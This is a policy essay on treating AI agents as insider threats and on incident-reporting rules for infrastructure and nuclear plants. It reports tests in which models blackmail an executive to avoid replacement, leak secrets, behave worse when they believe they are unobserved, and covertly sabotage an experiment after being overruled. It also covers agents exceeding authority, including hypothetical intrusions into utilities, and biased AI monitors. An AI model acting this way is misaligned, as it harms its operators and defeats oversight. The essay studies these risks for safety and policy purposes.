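Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* describes tests of 16 models from several developers. Each model played Alex, an email agent that could read all of a fictional company's messages and send its own without approval. In the main scenario, Alex had instructions to serve American interests. The emails revealed that the company was adopting a global strategy and would replace Alex that day with a model that supported the new strategy. They also revealed that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair.

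Anthropic also tested the threat of replacement without a conflict over goals. In a separate scenario with a conflict but no threat, a supposed rival company asked Alex for a military contractor's confidential blueprints. The table gives results for seven of the models, and each figure is based on 100 runs.

| Model | Blackmail: conflict and threat | Blackmail: threat only | Leaked blueprints: conflict only |
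|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | About 0% | 99% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | About 0% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | About 0% | About 0% | 44% |

All 16 models leaked the blueprints at least some of the time. When Anthropic removed both the conflict and the threat, no model blackmailed anyone and only one run produced a leak, so these conditions evidently caused the behaviour. Instructions not to use personal affairs as leverage or disclose confidential information reduced Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37%, and its leak rate from 96% to 75% (in a version that combined the conflict and the threat).

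The setting was very artificial. Anthropic repeatedly rewrote the scenarios to make two of its own models more likely to misbehave, and removed the honest alternatives. For example, employees had already failed to change the executive's mind, and Alex could not reach the chief executive or the rest of the board. Models generally preferred ethical options when they had them. The experiment shows that safety training at the time could fail badly under pressure, but the 96% figure does not estimate how often a real email agent would blackmail someone.

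A model vetted by testing could behave worse once it has access. In 500 runs of one version of the experiment, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was being tested. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was a test. The comparison is not conclusive, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour.

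### Results on newer models

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, from May 2026, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the original test. It also shows that a good score on a familiar test can mislead. After training on similar scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in very different situations. In experiments, training on examples of good behaviour reduced misalignment only from 22% to 15%, while training on examples that also explained the ethical reasons reduced it to 3%. Anthropic acknowledges that its audits cannot yet rule out catastrophic actions by a model acting on its own.

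In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for failures in new scenarios. In one, which they ran 20 times with each of 12 models, a coding agent at an AI company had objected to an experiment and the team had overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 runs, Kimi K2.6 made one hidden change, and the other ten models did nothing covert. Open interference without permission was more common. GPT-5.5 did this in seven runs and Claude Opus 4.8 in five.

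These figures also poorly predict behaviour at work. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that produced failures, and Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. Twenty runs is also very few, so by the statistical method they used, a model that showed no covert sabotage could still have a true rate of up to about 16%.

In 2025, Anthropic knew of no such case in real use. Lynch and colleagues cite a later case in which an autonomous agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who helps maintain a popular software library. He had rejected the agent's code, and the agent was trying to make him change his mind. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face also recognized that they were acting outside their assigned task.

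Other real incidents look more like mistakes. In the break-ins that Anthropic found in its own security tests, the company had wrongly told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. A person in that position would be an unwitting insider. Checking the network connection, rather than better vetting, would have prevented the harm.

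### Where the comparison breaks down

An employer can ask about an engineer's past jobs, debts and business interests. A new model has no life history, but testers can put it through thousands of situations overnight. Martin and Mercer think that evaluating a model might take only a day with enough resources.

Rare failures are hard to find by testing. Suppose a model misuses its access in one of every 10,000 tasks. A hundred tests would miss the problem 99% of the time, and a developer would need about 30,000 tests without a misuse to be 95% confident that the true rate was lower. If copies of the model carried out a million tasks a day, they would misuse their access about 100 times a day. Developers therefore need to test repeatedly, but this works only to the extent that the model behaves the same way in tests as it does at work.

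Using copies of the same model also weakens the rule that two people must approve a sensitive action. That rule works because two engineers seldom share the same weakness, but two copies of a model usually do. If a hidden instruction in a file fools the agent that requests access to model weights, it may also fool the copy that approves the request.

Martin and Mercer suggest having models from different vendors check one another. This should help, although AI monitors can be biased in ways that are hard to foresee. Lynch and colleagues asked models to judge whether another model had obeyed its instructions in cases where that model had refused on ethical grounds. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong answer 85.6% of the time when it was told that a truthful answer would train future models not to refuse, and 16.7% of the time when the consequence was reversed. Other companies' models had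 error rates of 1% to 14% in the first condition, but the cases involved values that Claude models are especially likely to defend. Developers should still require a person to make the most sensitive approvals.

An insider-threat programme looks for signs of motive, such as grievances, money trouble or a secret second job, none of which a model has. In Anthropic's experiment, the model's situation mattered most. Claude Opus 4 leaked blueprints in 84% of runs when its goal was to promote individual autonomy, but in 2% when its goal was to put ethical principles first. A company can therefore check whether an agent's instructions conflict with the company's current plans, and avoid giving agents sweeping goals.

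Deterrence probably would not work on a model, which cannot go to prison or lose its salary. Martin and Mercer would mainly try to deter outsiders who might manipulate the model. Their example of a sanction for the model itself is decommissioning, but the threat of replacement was one of the factors that led to blackmail in the experiment. A developer that plans to retire an agent should withdraw its permissions before the agent can read about the plan in its email.

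In other ways, models are easier to supervise than people. A company can record everything an agent does, read its written reasoning and stop it mid-task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes software that detects an attempt to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. If eleven of twelve such alarms were false, as in the earlier example of a company with 5,000 staff, the developer would lose some work but would not put eleven innocent people under suspicion. It can therefore use much more sensitive alarms for models than for employees.

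### Reporting the risks of internal use

Apollo's memo is mainly about models in government, but a developer's own unreleased models can have access to the code and equipment that produce the next generation of models. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), by Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposes a standard report on the risks of internal use.

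The proposed report would deal separately with models that misbehave on their own and with employees or contractors who misuse, alter or steal a model. The developer would assess the means, motive and opportunity to do harm in each case.

| | Means | Motive | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model acts on its own | Capability tests, including its ability to hide its reasoning | Tests that tempt it to misbehave; misbehaviour seen in use | Permissions, monitoring and attempts to defeat the controls |
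| Human insider | How much more the internal model helps with weapons or hacking than public models do | Vetting, security violations and the number of staff flagged | Number of staff at each access level, logging, limits on copying and security tests |

The indicators in the human-insider row, including how many people can access the model weights and how many can use versions with fewer safeguards, would go to regulators in a confidential annex. Information about models acting on their own would be more suitable for a public summary.

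Delaney and colleagues want the annex kept secret because details of vetting and monitoring would help a malicious employee. But if models are insiders too, a public description of how a company monitors them could help them avoid detection. Delaney and colleagues do ask developers to consider whether a misbehaving AI system could read the report when deciding what to redact. Developers should also keep the confidential version out of their models' training data and off any system their agents can search.

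A developer would update its report within 14 days if a new internal system, or a serious unforeseen incident, undermined its earlier argument that the risk was acceptable. Otherwise it would report every three months, the usual schedule for summaries under the state laws. Delaney and colleagues expect it to become harder over time to argue convincingly that a model is too weak to do harm. Developers would then have to rely more on evidence about motive, which is the hardest to measure.

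No law requires the full report or the annex, and the state laws let developers decide much of what their summaries contain. The annex would still be useful, because an official who already knew how many people could use an unprotected model could better judge a later report of its misuse.

### When an employee and a model are both involved

Delaney and colleagues do not set a rule for events that involve both a model and a human insider. Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025) covers harm caused largely by models and excludes threats in which intentional human harm plays a central role. If a company writes one report about models and another about staff, each team may assume the other has covered events that involve both.

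One of Lynch and colleagues' scenarios shows how hard such cases can be to classify, because the same model served as a user's tool in one run and acted against him in another. A fictional founder asked an AI agent on his laptop to help close down his company. In the first run, GPT-5.5 sent investors a misleading figure and removed a $35,000 payment to the founder from a company file. It refused only when he asked it to falsify board minutes. In the second run, it found evidence of the fraud, passed information from his files to a lawyer and warned the investors, although he had told it to stop.

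At a frontier developer, a mixed case might begin when an engineer tells an agent to copy data from a power company's test server that she has no permission to use. The agent copies the data, then finds a password and, without any instruction, enters the server that controls the substations. Staff stop it before the power goes off, and the incident might lead to several reports.

| Report | Who files it | What it covers |
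|---|---|---|
| Internal insider case | The developer's security team | The engineer's order |
| Police report | The developer, if it decides to involve the police | The order and the unauthorized access |
| Warning to the power company | The developer | Everything the agent did on both servers |
| Voluntary control-incident report to NIST and NSA | The developer | The agent's entry into the control server, which nobody ordered |
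| State report of a critical safety incident | The developer, but probably not required because nobody was hurt | The agent's actions, if it deceived the developer and raised catastrophic risk |
| EU serious-incident report | The developer, probably within five days if it has signed the Code and the Code covers the model | The cyberattack and the model's part in it |
| Infrastructure operator's report | The power company, if its own rules require one | The effect on its systems |

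If the engineer had ordered the agent to enter the control server, the agent would have been following instructions, and the control-incident report would no longer apply. If the agent had instead persuaded her to give it the password, she would be a manipulated insider, and the agent's conduct could still be a control incident. Martin and Mercer describe a similar possibility, in which a model tells a systems manager that it cannot do its work without more access.

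The developer has a reason to blame the engineer, because it can then treat the event as a personnel matter and protect its model's reputation. The engineer has good reason to claim that the agent acted alone. The developer should therefore put one person in charge of a single record that both the insider team and the model team use, and have each report cite any related ones. The first reports can leave open who was to blame, as in a case of theft. Investigators will need the exact text of the engineer's instruction to settle that question, so the developer should store it where neither the engineer nor the agent can change it.

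## Cyber incident reporting by critical infrastructure operators

When an AI agent breaks into a power company's control server, the power company may have to report the break-in, regardless of what the developer does. In the United States, that duty will soon come mainly from the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). Under the act, infrastructure operators will have to report a serious cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours. Congress left CISA to define who must report and which incidents are serious enough, and no one has to report under the act until the agency's final rule takes effect. CISA had still not published that rule in late November 2026.

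### The delayed final rule

CISA published its proposed rule, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), in April 2024. It missed the legal deadline of October 2025 for the final rule, and then its own targets of May and September 2026. Town hall meetings planned for spring 2026 slipped to June because of a funding gap at the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, according to Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026).

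On 1 October CISA sent the final rule to the White House office that reviews regulations, and it was still there on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). The review can take up to 90 days (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, 2026), so it could last until 30 December. The rule is expected to take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026).

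That article describes the terms of the 2024 proposal as if they were final, but the text now under review is not public and may differ. At the town halls, CISA officials repeatedly asked critics for exact wording and objective criteria, so some definitions may become clearer, but the officials did not promise to narrow the rule. Fein and colleagues expect the main requirements to stay largely the same, so the proposal is the best available guide.

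### Who would report, and what

The proposal would cover organizations in 16 critical infrastructure sectors if they are too large to count as small businesses or meet a test for their industry. A hospital with 100 beds would be a "covered entity" whatever its revenue, and so would a water system that serves more than 3,300 people. CISA estimated that about 316,000 organizations would have to comply, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). Jenner & Block's *CISA Announces Proposed Cyber Incident Reporting Rule* puts the total cost at about $1.4 billion by 2033, or roughly $4,400 per organization, though companies that suffer an incident will pay far more than those that only need to familiarize themselves with the rule.

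A covered entity would report a "substantial cyber incident", meaning one that has at least one of four effects on the entity. The examples in the table come from CISA, which says each case will depend on its facts.

| Effect on the covered entity | Would probably count | Would probably not count |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability | A large theft of data; an intruder with lasting access | A public website that is down for a few minutes |
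| Serious impact on the safety and resilience of operations | A noticeably higher risk of a chemical release at a water plant | – |
| Disruption of business or industrial operations | Ransomware that locks a company out of its control system | A short outage of one business system |
| Unauthorized access through a compromised cloud or service provider, or through the supply chain | Any detected intrusion by this route | An intrusion through a flaw in the company's own code |

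An incident is reportable only if the effect actually happened. CISA reads the act itself as requiring this, so it could not extend reporting to near misses. In the earlier example of an agent that tries three passwords at a water utility and fails, the utility would have nothing to report.

The 72-hour reporting period starts when the organization "reasonably believes" that a covered incident has occurred, much like the rule in Illinois. It starts even if the organization does not know the cause. The 24-hour period for reporting a ransom payment starts when the payment is made. The organization must then promptly send CISA any substantial new information until it tells the agency that the incident is over.

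A full report contains much more than the "short and plain statement" in the state AI laws. It covers the systems affected, the flaws the attacker used, the defences in place and anyone the organization believes responsible, as far as the organization knows them. It also gives the date the incident began and the date it was detected. The state AI laws and the EU's Code of Practice do not require the date of detection.

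Organizations would also have to keep their logs and other evidence for at least two years after the last required report. This duty would begin only when they reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so it would not cover logs deleted before then.

Critics told CISA that the definition would flood it with unimportant reports, according to *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. Others warned at the town halls that collecting companies' system designs and unrepaired flaws in one place would create a tempting target for hackers. The second objection is stronger because CISA can't take back stolen reports, though it can sort reports by importance. CISA seems open to asking for less. It could leave most of the technical detail out of the first report and still warn other operators in time.

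### Protections and subpoenas

Under the proposal, the public could not obtain CIRCIA reports through freedom-of-information requests. Regulators generally could not use information they got only from a report to take action against the company that filed it. Nobody could sue a company for filing a report, and courts could not admit the report, or drafts written solely to prepare it, as evidence.

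These protections would remove much of the legal risk that Hoefer sees in candid reports. A plaintiff could still ask for the company's logs and internal emails, but the company would be no worse off for having reported.

CISA could ask a covered entity for information if it had reason to think the entity had failed to report an incident. A news article might be reason enough. If the entity did not answer adequately within 72 hours, CISA's director could issue a subpoena, which the Attorney General could ask a federal court to enforce. Information obtained by subpoena would not have the protections given to reports, and CISA could pass it to prosecutors and regulators, so a company would be much better off reporting on time.

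State and local government bodies would have to report, but CISA could not send them these demands. Cities and local districts run many of the country's water systems, so the duty would be hard to enforce in much of that sector.

### Are frontier developers covered?

Information technology is one of the 16 sectors, though artificial intelligence is not. A frontier developer that sells access to its models would very likely fall within the information technology sector. The largest developers are also far too big to count as small businesses, so the proposal as written would very probably cover them.

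CISA could drop the size test, as many town hall participants wanted. A developer would then be covered only if it met one of the tests for technology companies, such as knowingly supplying software or services to the federal government. Any developer that sells its models to the Department of War would meet that test. Another test covers software designed to run with elevated privileges or direct access to computing resources, and a coding agent that can install programs and change system settings might well qualify. Foreign developers may not be covered, since Fein and colleagues say it is unclear whether the rule will apply outside the United States.

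CIRCIA would require a covered AI developer to report cyber incidents, but it would not make the developer's models critical infrastructure. Since 2001, US law has used that term for systems so vital that their loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy or public health. CISA's proposed rule would cover companies based on their sector and size, and a covered company would have to report incidents even on systems that are not critical. Coverage would therefore create no new duty for a developer to secure its models the way a grid operator must secure its control systems. Congress or the White House would have to impose that duty separately.

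Developers also supply other covered entities. When an incident reaches customers through a supplier's product, the supplier must report it only if the supplier is itself a covered entity and suffers one of the four effects. Damage to many customers could, however, add up to a substantial disruption of the supplier's own business.

### When the developer's own agent is the intruder

Under the proposal, an AI agent can cause a cyber incident, defined as an occurrence that "actually jeopardizes, without lawful authority," a system or the information on it. The definition does not require a human attacker, and the first three effects count regardless of cause. But the organization that suffers the effect is the one that must report it. If CIRCIA had been in force in July 2026, Hugging Face would probably have had to report the attack on its systems, if it was a covered entity. OpenAI would have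 had to report only what the agents did to OpenAI.

An incident report might have given early warning of the attack on Hugging Face. On 5 July, OpenAI's staff found that somebody had taken administrator control of a shared internal service. CISA says that even brief access to privileged credentials could be a substantial loss of confidentiality. If, on that day, OpenAI had reasonably believed that a reportable incident had occurred, its report would have been due on 8 July, three days before the attack began.

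OpenAI could have replied that its agents were not acting "without lawful authority" because it was running them itself, but the better reading is that they had exceeded their authority. OpenAI had asked them to attack test targets, and nobody had asked them to take over a service that other staff relied on. The proposal also excludes anything done in good faith at the request of the system's owner, which protects companies that hire people to test their security, but this exclusion fits badly for the same reason. The proposed definitions do not mention AI agents, so CISA should settle the question in the final rule or in guidance.

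Theft by an employee is a clearer case, because CISA would typically treat a meaningful theft of data as substantial, whether or not anyone has used the data. In the earlier example, the security team discovers on 8 March that an engineer has copied a model's weights. The developer would have to tell CISA by 11 March, two days before the probable deadline under the EU's code. The state AI laws would not require a report. CIRCIA may therefore be the most important US reporting rule for stolen model weights, although Congress did not have AI in mind when it passed the act. CISA's voluntary reporting form already includes a question about whether an incident involved an insider threat, according to MeriTalk.

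### Other reporting rules for operators

CIRCIA would join several older rules. CIP-008 is a mandatory reliability standard for the North American power grid. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) issued its pipeline directives after a ransomware attack shut down the Colonial Pipeline in 2021. Companies listed on US stock exchanges disclose serious incidents to investors on Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Form 8-K. The EU's NIS2 directive covers energy, water, health, cloud computing and other sectors.

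| Rule | Trigger | Time allowed | Recipient | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA (proposed) | A substantial cyber incident, or a ransom payment | 72 hours from a reasonable belief; 24 hours from payment | CISA | No |
| CIP-008 | Compromise or disruption of certain grid systems, or an attempt to compromise them | 1 hour after the company determines that an incident is reportable; end of the next day for an attempt | The power industry's information-sharing centre and CISA | No |
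| Pipeline directives | Unauthorized access, malicious software, or another event that disrupts or could disrupt operations | 24 hours after identification | CISA | No |
| SEC Form 8-K | An incident that matters to investors ("material") | 4 business days after the company decides that it is material | The SEC | Yes |
| NIS2 | An incident that causes, or could cause, severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others | 24 hours from awareness for a warning; 72 hours for a fuller notice; final report a month later | A national authority or response team | Usually not, but authorities may inform the public |

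CIP-008 shows that a mandatory system can include near misses. If an agent tried three passwords on a control system at a major substation, the grid operator would probably have to report the attempt by the end of the next day. The standard previously required a report only if an incident had actually disrupted the grid's reliability tasks. Grid operators reported no incidents for 2015 and 2016, although federal responders had dealt with dozens in the energy sector. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission pointed this out in 2018 and ordered a wider trigger. If California's first annual summary of critical safety incidents lists none, the state's legislators could consider whether its reporting trigger is also too narrow.

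Form 8-K is much less useful as a warning, because the reporting deadline runs from when the company decides that an incident is material. It must decide without unreasonable delay, but a large company might reasonably conclude that an attack on one small plant doesn't matter to investors. NIS2 is the only one of the five that requires a company, where appropriate, to tell its customers about a significant incident likely to affect them.

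### Fifty-two requirements

In September 2023 the Department of Homeland Security counted 52 federal requirements to report cyber incidents: 45 in force, administered by 22 agencies, and seven proposed. That count is now three years old, and CIRCIA will add to it. A new rule for federal contractors may also add to it. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Expects Final CIRCIA Rule in September* (2026) listed that rule among those due this autumn. The rule's 2023 draft gave contractors eight hours to report. The rule would affect any frontier developer that sells to the government.

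To reduce the duplication, CIRCIA exempts a company from reporting to CISA if it already reports substantially similar information to another federal agency within a similar time, and the two agencies have an agreement to share it. The proposal named no existing rule that qualified. One obstacle is timing, since a public company may file its Form 8-K long after CISA's 72-hour deadline. Another is content, since a grid operator reports within an hour, but its first notice covers little more than the effect, the method of attack and how far the intruder got. Defence contractors have a better chance of qualifying, because they already report to the Department of War within 72 hours, according to Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates*.

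The 2023 count came with a model definition of a reportable incident, which CISA used when it drafted the proposal. Industry groups still complained that CISA had added a new duty without aligning the existing ones. In September 2026 Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). Fein and colleagues thought, based on the town halls, that any real alignment could be limited.

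Sharing one form would be easier than agreeing on one deadline. A grid operator has good reason to report within an hour and a bank may not, but both could enter the facts once and let the government pass them on. Pipeline and grid operators already send their reports to CISA, so the agency could start by not asking them for the same facts again. Frontier developers would gain less, because the exception covers only reports to federal agencies and they would still have to report separately to the states and the EU.

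### The 2024 framework for AI in infrastructure

The federal government has tried once to set out what AI developers and infrastructure operators should do for each other. In November 2024, the Department of Homeland Security published a voluntary framework of roles and responsibilities for AI in critical infrastructure. The department developed it with an advisory board whose members included the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic.

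The framework divided responsibilities among cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and government. Developers were to test their models for dangerous capabilities and support independent assessments of the riskier ones. Cloud providers were to watch for unusual activity and set up clear ways to report it. Operators were to monitor how AI systems performed and share the results with developers.

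The framework had little time to be adopted before January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the advisory board and the department ended the memberships of its advisory committees. No agency turned the framework into binding rules, so it is now mainly of historical interest. According to ExecutiveGov, officials announced in February 2026 that they were developing a new framework for collaboration on AI security.

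### A night at a water utility

A hypothetical case shows why operators and developers need to exchange information. Suppose CISA's proposal is in force as written. A private water company serves 40,000 people. A frontier developer is testing an agent on research tasks and asks it to estimate how much electricity water pumps use. The agent finds a contractor's password in an old manual online. At 01:10 on Saturday, it logs in to the water company's pumping station and switches off two pumps to see how much power consumption falls. It finishes its estimate but never switches the pumps back on.

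By 04:00 half the town has no water. Staff restart the pumps by hand at 07:00 and blame an electrical fault. At 10:00 on Sunday a technician finds the unknown login. The company now reasonably believes that somebody broke into its systems and disrupted its operations, so its report to CISA is due by 10:00 on Wednesday.

| Question | What the utility can find out | What only the developer can know |
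|---|---|---|
| Who did it? | Somebody using a cloud provider's network address | Which model it was, and that nobody told it to touch the pumps |
| Why? | Nothing | The agent wanted to measure the pumps' power consumption |
| How did it get in? | With a contractor's password | Where it found the password, and whether it gave it to other agents |
| Is it over? | There have been no more logins | Whether other copies are still working on the same task |
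| Who else is affected? | Nothing | The agent also logged in to two other utilities and changed nothing |

With the utility's report, CISA could tell other customers of the same contractor to change their passwords. But the space for the responsible party would be blank, and investigators would probably start looking for a criminal or a foreign government. The two other utilities might not report, because a brief login that changed nothing may not count as a substantial incident.

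If the developer reads the agent's transcript on Monday, it does not have to report what it finds to CISA, because its own systems suffered no harm. CISA could not subpoena the developer either, because its subpoena power is for finding out whether a covered entity failed to report its own incident. The state AI laws would probably not require a report, and the federal practices of October 2026 are voluntary. CISA could therefore have the utility's report for months without learning what the developer found in the transcript.

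The result would be different if the utility had bought the agent and given it permission to run the pumps. An agent that made a bad decision within that permission would arguably not have acted "without lawful authority", so the outage would not count as a cyber incident. The utility might still have to report while it suspected an intruder, but not if it knew from the start that its own software was at fault. CISA might never learn that an AI system was responsible, even though the town would have been without water for just as long.

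If the company served 3,000 people, it would fall below the size threshold for water systems, as most US community water systems do. In June 2026 Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, told Congress that obscurity may no longer protect such operators (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). He argued that skilled attackers used to find small, poorly defended targets not worth the effort, and that automation will change this. A full CIRCIA report would be a heavy burden for a utility with three employees, but a telephone call to CISA would not, and the developer could supply most of the technical detail.

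For that to happen, the developer would have to be required to report. Congress could amend CIRCIA to require a developer that learns its system has caused a substantial incident at another organization to notify both that organization and CISA within a day. The notice would need to include only the model, the task, the times and any other systems the agent had reached. In this case, CISA would have the developer's notice on Tuesday, a day before the utility's report was due, and could warn the other two utilities that an agent had accessed their controls.

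## Event reporting and insider controls at nuclear power plants

When equipment stops working, the cause may be a fault, a mistake or sabotage, and at first nobody may know which. In US nuclear power, one regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), deals with all three. It receives the reports when a pump fails or somebody breaks in, and it also sets the rules for how plants vet and supervise their staff. This makes it a useful model for a frontier developer that wants to connect its incident reports with its insider-threat programme. However, in May 2025 the president ordered the NRC to reduce unnecessary burdens, and the agency is now loosening many of its rules.

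### One, four or eight hours

Suppose technicians test a pump that would cool a reactor after a shutdown. It fails at 09:00, and they find the same fault in the backup pump. The reactor is running normally and nobody is in danger, but the plant must telephone the NRC by 17:00 because the fault could have prevented a safety system from doing its job. If the backup had worked, this rule would not require a call.

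The deadlines below come from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, as it stood in July 2026. The operating limits in the table are conditions of the plant's licence, such as which equipment must work before the reactor may run.

| Time allowed | Examples of events |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | The plant declares an emergency, or breaks its operating limits because safety requires it |
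| 4 hours | The operating limits force a shutdown; the protection system trips a running reactor; the plant plans a news release about a safety matter |
| 8 hours | A fault seriously weakens the plant's safety; a fault could have stopped a safety system from working; a contaminated person goes to hospital |

Control-room staff can recognize most of these events during the shift in which they happen. They don't have to decide whether an event made a catastrophe more likely, which AI developers may have to do under the state AI laws. A plant can also withdraw its report if engineers later find that the event didn't qualify, so it loses little by reporting an event before analysing it.

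For most of these events, the reporting period starts when the event occurs. That is reasonable in a control room, where alarms alert staff to problems, but it would have been useless for the false tip in Philadelphia, which Anthropic found after 72 days. Nuclear plants also find some faults late, and the rule covers events discovered up to three years after they occur.

After the first call, the plant must immediately report any worsening of its condition, the results of its checks, and "information related to plant behavior that is not understood". AI developers could use a similar duty, which might have made OpenAI's on-call staff raise the network scanning of 27 June with somebody outside the team.

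The Nuclear Regulatory Commission says it needs immediate reports because it may have to act or answer a worried public. It can't answer the public if it learns about an accident from the newspapers, so news releases trigger reports just as broken safety systems do.

The NRC shortened its list of triggers in 2000, when *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* removed the requirement to report events of little or no safety significance. By then the agency had 17 years of reports under its 1983 rule, so it could judge which ones were useful. The states that regulate AI have started with a narrow trigger, so they will find it harder to learn what they are missing. The NRC proposed overhauling its operational oversight rules in September 2026, according to Nuclear News' *NRC issues final rule on ACRS reform*, so the nuclear list may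 change again and the current text is the best source for deadlines.

### The written report

In the pump example, the plant must also send a written "licensee event report" within 60 days of discovery, by 2 May. The report covers the state of the plant beforehand, what happened and when, and the cause of each equipment failure or human error, if known. It assesses the consequences for safety, describes the repairs and changes that should prevent a repeat, and lists similar earlier events at the plant. If a technician installed the wrong part in both pumps, the plant has to explain the circumstances, such as a confusing procedure, rather than just blame the technician.

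This is far more than the state AI laws require. The EU's Code of Practice calls for a similar root-cause analysis but allows 60 days from the day the company resolves the incident. A nuclear plant's 60 days start when it discovers the problem, so leaving it unresolved doesn't extend the deadline. If the plant still doesn't know the cause on 2 May, it says so in its report and sends a supplement later.

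The NRC publishes most telephone notices and written reports with the plant's name, but withholds security details that would help an attacker. Nuclear companies have operated under this practice for decades. The state AI laws keep individual reports secret, so a laboratory can't read about a rival's failure and check whether it has the same problem.

### Separate deadlines for attacks

Physical attacks have their own, faster schedule. A plant must notify the NRC within 15 minutes of an actual or expected attack, and within eight hours of the least serious security events, with one-hour and four-hour deadlines in between. Cyberattacks have a third schedule:

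| Time allowed | Cyber event |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | An attack harms a safety, security or emergency function |
| 4 hours | An attack could have caused such harm, or the suspected attacker is somebody with authorized access |
| 8 hours | Somebody's behaviour suggests that they are gathering information for an attack |
| 24 hours | The plant records weaknesses in its own cyber defences and tracks them until it has fixed them |

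Under the four-hour row, a plant that suspects an employee of tampering with its computers must call the NRC within four hours, even if it can't yet prove anything. The eight-hour row extends reporting to warning signs. Inside Government Contracts' *NRC Draft Cybersecurity Breach Rules* (2014) quotes a 2014 draft that covered any "observed behavior, activities, or statements" that pointed to a possible attack, and the final rule kept much the same idea.

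No plant has ever used the separate system for reporting cyber incidents, although it is excellent on paper. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposed rule published in June, says that plants have reported these incidents through the ordinary safety and physical security channels. The agency now wants to abolish the separate cyber notices and have plants choose a channel according to what the event affected. An official who looked only at the cyber channel would have seen no incidents. Governments that are designing forms for AI incidents, cyberattacks and insider cases could easily create another unused channel. It would be simpler to ask first what stopped working and classify the event later.

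The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also proposes to drop the written follow-up to the 15-minute and eight-hour security notices. Its staff would go to the site immediately after an attack, and inspectors would review the plant's records of minor events on their next routine visit. No inspectors make such visits to AI developers, so a government that also dropped written follow-ups for AI incidents would lose most of the information about them.

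### Grading events and warning other plants

The public usually hears about nuclear events through an international scale from 0 to 7, on which Three Mile Island was a 5 and Chernobyl a 7. Most reportable events score 0, so the scale is too coarse for engineers. For its own oversight, the NRC colour-codes inspection findings from green to red by how much they affect safety.

The NRC has also estimated the chance that an event would have led to reactor core damage, taking the reported failures as given. Suppose a reactor's two backup cooling pumps were out of order for a month, the chance of needing them in that month was 1 in 100, and the chance that every other way of cooling the reactor would then have failed was 1 in 50. The chance of core damage would be 1 in 5,000. The NRC has traditionally called an event a precursor if this chance was at least 1 in a million, and a significant precursor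 if it was at least 1 in 1,000, so this event would be a precursor but not a significant one.

Nobody can do this calculation for AI, because there are no good figures to put into it. For the agent that tries three passwords at a water utility, an analyst would need to know how often agents guess correctly, how often monitors stop them in time and what agents do once inside. A developer's severity levels will rest on judgement for some years, which is another reason to report the facts along with the score.

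Grading is of little use if the warning doesn't reach the people who need it. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators, misled by their instruments, thought the reactor had enough water and cut back its emergency supply. They recovered in time. Engineers at the reactor's designer urged the company to warn its other customers, but no clear warning went out. In March 1979 operators at Three Mile Island, where the reactor came from the same company, made the same mistake, and much of the core melted.

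The industry responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations that year. The institute collects reports from plants and identifies those relevant to other plants. It sends recommendations to its members, then sends teams to check whether the plants have followed them. The resulting grades are confidential, but company heads see them and insurers take them into account. The NRC sends its own notices and can demand a written answer. Wei and Heim note that the International Atomic Energy Agency runs three reporting systems, one each for power plants, fuel facilities and research reactors.

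The Frontier Model Forum also lets competitors share information, but it doesn't inspect its members' laboratories and might struggle to get the power to do so. A nuclear operator in Georgia loses little by helping one in Arizona, and both would suffer from the stricter rules that follow an accident anywhere. AI developers also have an interest in preventing accidents at other companies, but they sell to the same customers, and a detailed account of how an agent escaped may also reveal how the company trains it.

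### Vetting and watching staff

An electrician who wants to work unescorted at a US nuclear plant must first agree to a background investigation. The company confirms her identity and past jobs, checks her credit history, asks other people about her character, and has the FBI check her fingerprints for a criminal record. She must also take a psychological test, which a qualified clinician evaluates, and pass drug and alcohol tests. If the company turns her down, she can see why and ask for a review. Plants share these results, so she can't get around a denial by applying to another plant.

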